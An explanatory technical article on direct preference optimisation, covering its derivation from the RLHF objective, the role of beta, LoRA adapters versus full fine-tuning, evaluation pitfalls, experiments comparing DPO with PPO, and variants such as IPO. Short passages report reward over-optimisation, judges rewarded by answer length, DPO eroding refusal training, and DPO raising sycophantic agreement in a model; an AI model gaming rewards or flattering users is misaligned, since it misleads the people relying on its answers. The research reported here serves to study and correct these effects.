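# Aligning language models with DPO: the coefficient beta, and how adapters compare with full fine-tuning

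## Preference data, reward models and adapters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response in each pair as the better one. Researchers introduced it in May 2023 as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI credited for much of the success of the first ChatGPT. Anyone who uses DPO has to set a coefficient, beta, which balances fitting the preferences against staying close to the model that training started from. They also have to decide whether to train every weight of the model or only a small set of added ones, known as an adapter. Adapters take far fewer resources to train and store. Whether they match the quality of full fine-tuning has to be tested, and the result depends partly on how one measures quality.

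### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens in a huge body of text. This requires no human labels because the correct tokens are already in the text, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) explains. A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

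Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by raising the probability of each token in them. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris. But because the examples only show what to write, they don't teach the model which of two passable answers people would prefer, or what to avoid.

Preference training supplies that information. It is any training on judgements that one response is better than another, and DPO is one method of doing it. Each training example has three parts: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Lambert gives a case in which the two responses came from the same model:

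| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g |
| Preferred response | "Golden swimmer, circling slow, / Gleaming scales in water's glow…" |
| Rejected response | "In circles bright, the goldfish glides…" |

The rejected poem is good, but it doesn't satisfy the prompt stored in the example, because the model wrote it for a prompt that left out the rule about the letter g. The pair was built this way, so nobody had to judge it by hand. In most datasets, though, a human annotator or a language model chooses the preferred response. "Preferred" only means better than the other response in the pair, so both may be correct or both may be wrong.

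Preference training is now one of several training stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Recipes from 2026 often add a stage that merges several specialist models into one.

### Reward models and RLHF

To train on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to a score. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a number, its reward $r(x, y)$, and takes the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to be the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

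$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The Bradley-Terry model simplifies preferences by putting all responses to a prompt on a single scale, although people's choices are sometimes circular and different people want different things. When annotators disagree about a pair, the model can only represent the disagreement as a smaller difference in reward.

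Classical RLHF builds on this rule in three steps. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses.
2. They trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Training minimised $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
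3. They ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm named PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In the third step, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained hard enough to maximise its score will produce responses that score well but aren't what people want. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

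The standard defence is a penalty on drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures the drift. In words, it is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of how much more probable the policy makes each response than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

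The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that moves to 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.37. If the reference model instead gives one response a probability of only 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the divergence is 2.8. The divergence is therefore largest when the policy often writes things the reference model would almost never write. It isn't a true distance, since swapping the two models changes the value. No one can sum over all possible responses, so trainers sample responses from the policy and average the log-ratio.

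The RLHF objective combines the two quantities:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Beta sets how heavily KL divergence counts against that reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, one more unit of KL divergence improves the objective only if it brings more than 0.1 units of reward. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model and gives the reward less influence.

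DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that researchers turned to DPO mainly because they found RLHF computationally demanding and unstable to train. Beta also appears in the DPO loss, though its effect in practice is less predictable than its description as an exchange rate suggests.

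### Full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA

Any of these objectives can be used to train all of a model's parameters or only some of them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This takes a lot of memory because the hardware has to hold each weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running statistics for it. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion. Each fine-tuned version is also a complete copy of the model, which someone has to store and serve.

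An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters attached to a frozen model. Where it can attach follows from how a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes information along. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

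Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's computation, which is mostly multiplication by weight matrices. (Strictly, a layer adds to the stream twice, once after its attention step and once after its feed-forward step.) One can adapt the model by changing these matrices, inserting another small computation, or adding a correction to the stream. Prompt tuning instead leaves the layers unchanged and places trained vectors in the context before the user's text, which uses up some of the model's context length.

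Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, conjectured that the change a weight matrix needs during fine-tuning is simple enough to write as a product of two thin matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

where $x$ is now the layer's input vector, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and training touches only $A$ and $B$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. With the common Adam optimiser, tuning it does roughly the same job as tuning the learning rate.

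Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the frozen one. If the frozen model is the SFT model that also serves as the reference, the KL divergence at the first step is also zero. One of the two matrices has to be non-zero because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so if both were zero, neither would ever change. This initialization is still the usual convention after five years, and *BaLoRA* (2026), a variant of the method, uses it.

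The saving is easy to work out. Take one weight matrix of 4096 by 4096, a typical size in a model with several billion parameters, and a rank of 16:

$$\text{full fine-tuning: } 4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

$$\text{LoRA: } 16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$$

For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 0.78% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. It also restricts the update to a rank of at most 16, while full fine-tuning could in principle produce an update of rank 4096. The number of trained parameters is proportional to the LoRA rank, so rank 64 would train 3.1%. The share of parameters trained in a whole model also depends on how many of its matrices get an adapter, which is one of several settings that matter for preference training.

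Adapters reduce training memory by much less than they reduce the number of trained parameters, because the frozen weights must still be held in memory. With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB, a factor of about 10,000. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, a factor of between three and four.

After training, one can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ and discard the adapter, so a merged LoRA model runs as fast as the original. Adapters that insert extra layers can't be merged this way. In tests on GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues found that two such designs slowed the model by 21% and 30% when it handled one short input at a time, but by only 2% to 3% on large batches of longer inputs.

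LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in most of the original tests, which covered text classification, summarisation and translating questions into database queries, but did not involve preference pairs. Li and colleagues call LoRA the standard approach for fine-tuning large models, but they emphasise mechanisms over published scores because results from different models, datasets and evaluation protocols are often hard to compare fairly.

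### How researchers measure the result

Held-out loss, the training loss computed on examples kept out of training, is the easiest measure to compute, but it can get worse while the model improves. Ouyang and colleagues found that the held-out loss of their SFT models began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes kept improving the models' scores from both the reward model and human judges. In DPO the loss also depends on beta, so losses from runs with different values of beta can't be compared directly.

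Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model scores the preferred response higher. For a DPO model, the score is the implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the response. Multiplying by a positive beta doesn't change which response scores higher, so accuracy is comparable between runs with different betas. A perfect score isn't a realistic target. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on their judgements reached 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training set and 69.6% for labellers outside it. A more serious limitation is that reward accuracy tests only how a model scores supplied responses, so a model can rank two answers correctly and still write a poor one.

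Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, so it means little unless the other model is named. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of the time against plain GPT-3, but 71% against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Win rate also depends on the judge. Most recent studies use a language model as the judge instead of people, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, so a method can raise its win rate just by making the model's answers longer.

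*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for the effect of answer length on AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction doesn't fully remove the influence of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single trained model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. A gap of two or three points between two training methods could therefore still come from length.

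Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. They don't measure whether people like the answers, but they do catch damage that a win rate can hide. InstructGPT got worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tests even as human judges came to prefer it, a decline its developers called an alignment tax. Small differences on benchmarks deserve little weight. Lambert reports that repeated runs of the same evaluation typically vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, so an adapter that scores one point below full fine-tuning on one benchmark may be just as good. Test questions that leak into training data can also distort scores. The Tülu 3 paper reports that questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, appear among the prompts of UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used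 to train many of the best-known DPO models. A model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore score better on TruthfulQA partly because it has seen the questions.

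## How DPO trains a model on comparisons

DPO treats preference training as a classification problem in which the model should identify which of two responses to a prompt the annotator preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy's probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, already define a reward. This follows from the RLHF objective by a short piece of algebra.

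### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt $x$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can go inside the same expectation as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy is best:

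$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

The reward term equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, so it can join the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. These products don't generally sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

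$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model's distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over beta. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the first has a reward higher by beta, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

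Earlier work on reinforcement learning already contained this solution, but nobody can compute it for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

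In the Bradley-Terry model the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The last step puts the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and looks for the weights $\theta$ under which the recorded preferences are most probable. That gives the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the dataset:

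$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[ \log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta) \big]$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the margin, the preferred response's gain in log-probability over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain:

$$m_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss is the one used to train an RLHF reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. A training step needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model, so the policy never has to generate text. Since the reference model is frozen, a trainer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training starts.

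The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, although a similar loss exists for rankings of more than two responses. It also assumes that beta is positive and that the reference model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written as an implicit reward in exactly one way, after adding a term that depends only on the prompt. Dropping the separate reward model therefore loses no generality.

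Two further assumptions are harder to satisfy in practice. The first is that the model can reach the optimum over all possible distributions. A real network can represent only some of them, and training may not find the best one. The second is that the pairs contain enough information to determine the reward. RLHF measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy generates during training. In DPO, according to Liu and colleagues, the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model's probabilities for the responses in the dataset.

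### What one update does

Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front scales the update by the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering. This probability is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical. Pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the update, while pairs that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin count almost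 in full.

Without this weight, training can ruin the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, but doesn't use the weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

The table below follows one pair at $\beta = 0.1$. Log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

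| | Before training | Preferred up, rejected down | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, change from reference | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Rejected response, change from reference | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Margin | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Beta times margin | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In the middle column, the preferred response has become about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one has fallen to 37% of its former probability. The loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554. The model now gives the correct ordering a probability of 57%, so the pair's gradient keeps most of its initial weight. To reach 95% at this beta, the margin would have to grow to about 29 nats. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so 29 nats spread over 300 tokens is only about 0.1 nats per token.

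In the right-hand column both responses have become less probable, and the loss is exactly the same.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and did not meaningfully tune either value.

The most controlled task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-2 large wrote four completions for each of 25,000 short openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which yielded six pairs per opening. Since the classifier also served as the true reward, the researchers could plot each method's reward against its KL divergence. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

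The DPO paper reports a summarisation experiment that trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO did not. When the same two models summarised news articles, which were not in their preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

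People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they didn't, which would have made PPO the winner. Rafailov and colleagues used the instructions that asked for concision for their main results because GPT-4's choices then matched people's better. A four-point lead in this kind of test is thus smaller than the seven-point effect of rewording the judge's instructions.

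The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Pythia-2.8B and a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. Of the methods that take little compute, only DPO produced answers that beat the dataset's preferred responses. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The 128-answer method stood in for PPO because a publicly available PPO model did no better than the base Pythia model. The initial evidence that DPO equals or beats PPO therefore came mostly from film reviews and Reddit summaries.

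### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In practice, the average log-probability of the preferred responses often falls even as the loss falls as intended, as in the right-hand column of the worked example. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The displacement is harmless if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, but it can defeat the purpose of the training if they mean something quite different.

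Razin and colleagues first reproduced the effect by training models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. With only one prompt and one token per answer, neither conflicting examples nor long responses can be the cause.

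Their explanation lies in how a language model picks a token. It computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, $W_z$. Training on a pair of single-token answers shifts the hidden vector along the difference $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the tokens that gain most are those with the largest value of

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

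If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including the negative meaning. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may happen to favour "Yes".

For longer responses, the corresponding quantity depends on the hidden vectors at every position. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of those vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, which they call CHES, as

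$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. Groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, barely predicted displacement.

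*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step on an isolated pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, but also raised the probability of other responses with a similar meaning. Such spillover between pairs is another possible cause of displacement.

The effect can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model write two answers to each request, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the model with DPO on its own pairs. Both models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After training, Llama's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

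Several remedies worked in that experiment. Adding a supervised term to the loss to directly raise the preferred response's probability prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further than the supervised term did. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses also caused no displacement. Later work has changed the loss in other ways. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with another measure of drift, which reduced displacement in tests on a few models and datasets. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the effect to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a regularising term that kept the preferred responses' likelihood roughly steady under DPO.

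How much this matters outside safety training is less clear. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. Raising the preferred response also isn't always desirable. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a test in which supervised training on the preferred responses alone made the model worse on every evaluation, while DPO on the full pairs made it better. The useful information was evidently in how the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones.

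### Training on fixed data

Standard DPO trains on responses collected before training began. As the policy changes, it starts to write responses that no pair in the dataset covers, and the loss does not correct them.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the problem with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C zero, and the only training pair prefers A to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, so a policy that puts 0.1 on A and 0.9 on C has the same loss as one that always answers A. RLHF could never produce that policy, because its KL divergence from the reference would be infinite. Giving C a reference probability of exactly zero breaks one of DPO's stated assumptions, and real language models don't do this. But the practical concern remains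 if C's probability is very small. An RLHF policy that drifted towards C would soon generate it and incur the KL penalty, whereas DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training and so wouldn't detect the drift.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO did much better than DPO in their experiments. They started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and trained it on a safety dataset. The share of safe answers was 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same dataset, DPO's figure rose to 71.8%. Running DPO in rounds, with the latest model generating new responses and a reward model labelling them, raised it to 99.9% by the third round, but the answers were still less helpful than PPO's. On competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and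 none after DPO. The DPO model produced meaningless code, so its result looks more like a collapsed training run than a fair measure of the method.

PPO needed careful tuning to do this well. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, the model it started from scored 38.6%, and training with a basic version of PPO lowered that to 18.0%. Normalising the training signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%.

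The gap was much smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used both methods to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on the same five preference datasets. PPO led by 0.7 points on average across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It also led by an average of 2.3 points on safety, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset of chatbot users' votes, on which DPO had done unusually badly. The choice of data made more difference than the choice of method, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

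Neither comparison separates the effect of fresh data from that of the algorithm. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by keeping the DPO loss and changing only how often the model that writes the training responses receives the latest weights. The offline version never updates that model, the fully online version updates it after every step, and the semi-online versions update it less often. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For open-ended requests, a reward model chose the best and worst responses to form each pair, and for mathematics, a program checked the answers.

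| Training method | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Offline DPO improved the model considerably, but fresh responses added another 30 points of win rate and about 5 points in mathematics. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave lower win rates but showed the same pattern, with 38.3% for offline DPO and 60.1% for online DPO. Updating every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating every step, and in mathematics every 100 steps was enough. With fresh responses, DPO did at least about as well as GRPO on both measures. Most of the weakness that earlier studies attributed to DPO may therefore come from stale data rather than from the loss. However, Lanchantin and colleagues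 needed a reward model or an answer-checking program to label the new responses, and DPO was meant to remove the need for a reward model.

The benefit of online training also varies with the model and the task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models within a single codebase. All the models were trained on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, an online method related to GRPO scored 58.0% to DPO's 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but 32.5% to DPO's 34.0% at 0.5 billion. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another. Li had no online results for the larger models.

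### Where DPO is used now

Among openly documented models, DPO is still used mainly as the middle stage of a three-stage recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tülu 3 used this recipe, as did Olmo 3 and OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, still lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of a recipe. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such detection, documents the same sequence for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

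The Olmo 3 team tested whether the middle stage, DPO, improves the final model. They ran the same final reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO beforehand, for 1,000 steps each. Starting from the DPO model gave consistently better results, although the model without DPO nearly matched it on some of the tasks that reinforcement learning targets directly, such as a 2025 mathematics competition.

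DPO can also introduce faults that later training doesn't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model agrees with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs built by a fixed heuristic, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse responses, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the heuristic pairs alone, so how the pairs are made accounts for at least part of the increase.

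Other open recipes from 2026 leave out DPO. Mellum 2 goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check the answer to every prompt in the training set, so there is no need for a reward model, which could add noise. *Rufus-Air* (2026) covers open-ended requests, whose answers a program can't check. Its developers considered DPO for that stage but chose reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model, because they wanted to train on the model's own responses rather than on a fixed dataset.

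## How the main variants change the DPO loss

DPO assumes that preference data come in pairs, that the labels are correct, that the Bradley-Terry model describes them and that a reference model is at hand. Researchers have since proposed losses that relax each of these assumptions. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, likens the excitement over such work in 2024 to that over reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. Several variants are now options in standard software. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, lists IPO and others as loss types of a single DPO trainer, so switching takes one changed argument. The settings don't carry over so easily, because beta means something different in most of these losses. (Other variants keep the DPO loss and adjust beta during training.)

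### A limit on the margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) stops the margin from growing without limit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a case where people always prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy never produces the worse response, whatever the value of beta. Few real preferences are unanimous, but a typical dataset has only one label per pair, so the data look unanimous even if 20% of people would have chosen the other response. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

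They argue that RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model fits the labels imperfectly and so never outputs infinite rewards. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no reward model.

IPO keeps the KL penalty of the RLHF objective but replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. This probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty. It also doesn't require all responses to lie on a single scale, so preferences may be circular. The loss for one pair is a squared distance between the margin and a fixed target:

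$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left( m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for the margin is 5 nats, and doubling beta halves it. The gradient is zero when the margin reaches the target and reverses if the margin overshoots. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and people always prefer the first. The best IPO policy gives the first response a probability of 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 62% at $\beta = 1$, while the best DPO policy gives it 100% in both cases.

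Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no prompts. When one response beat all the others in the data, DPO converged on it at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as $\beta$ rose. In a problem with circular preferences, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ favoured a response that beat one alternative 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. IPO favoured the response that beat each of its alternatives 75% of the time.

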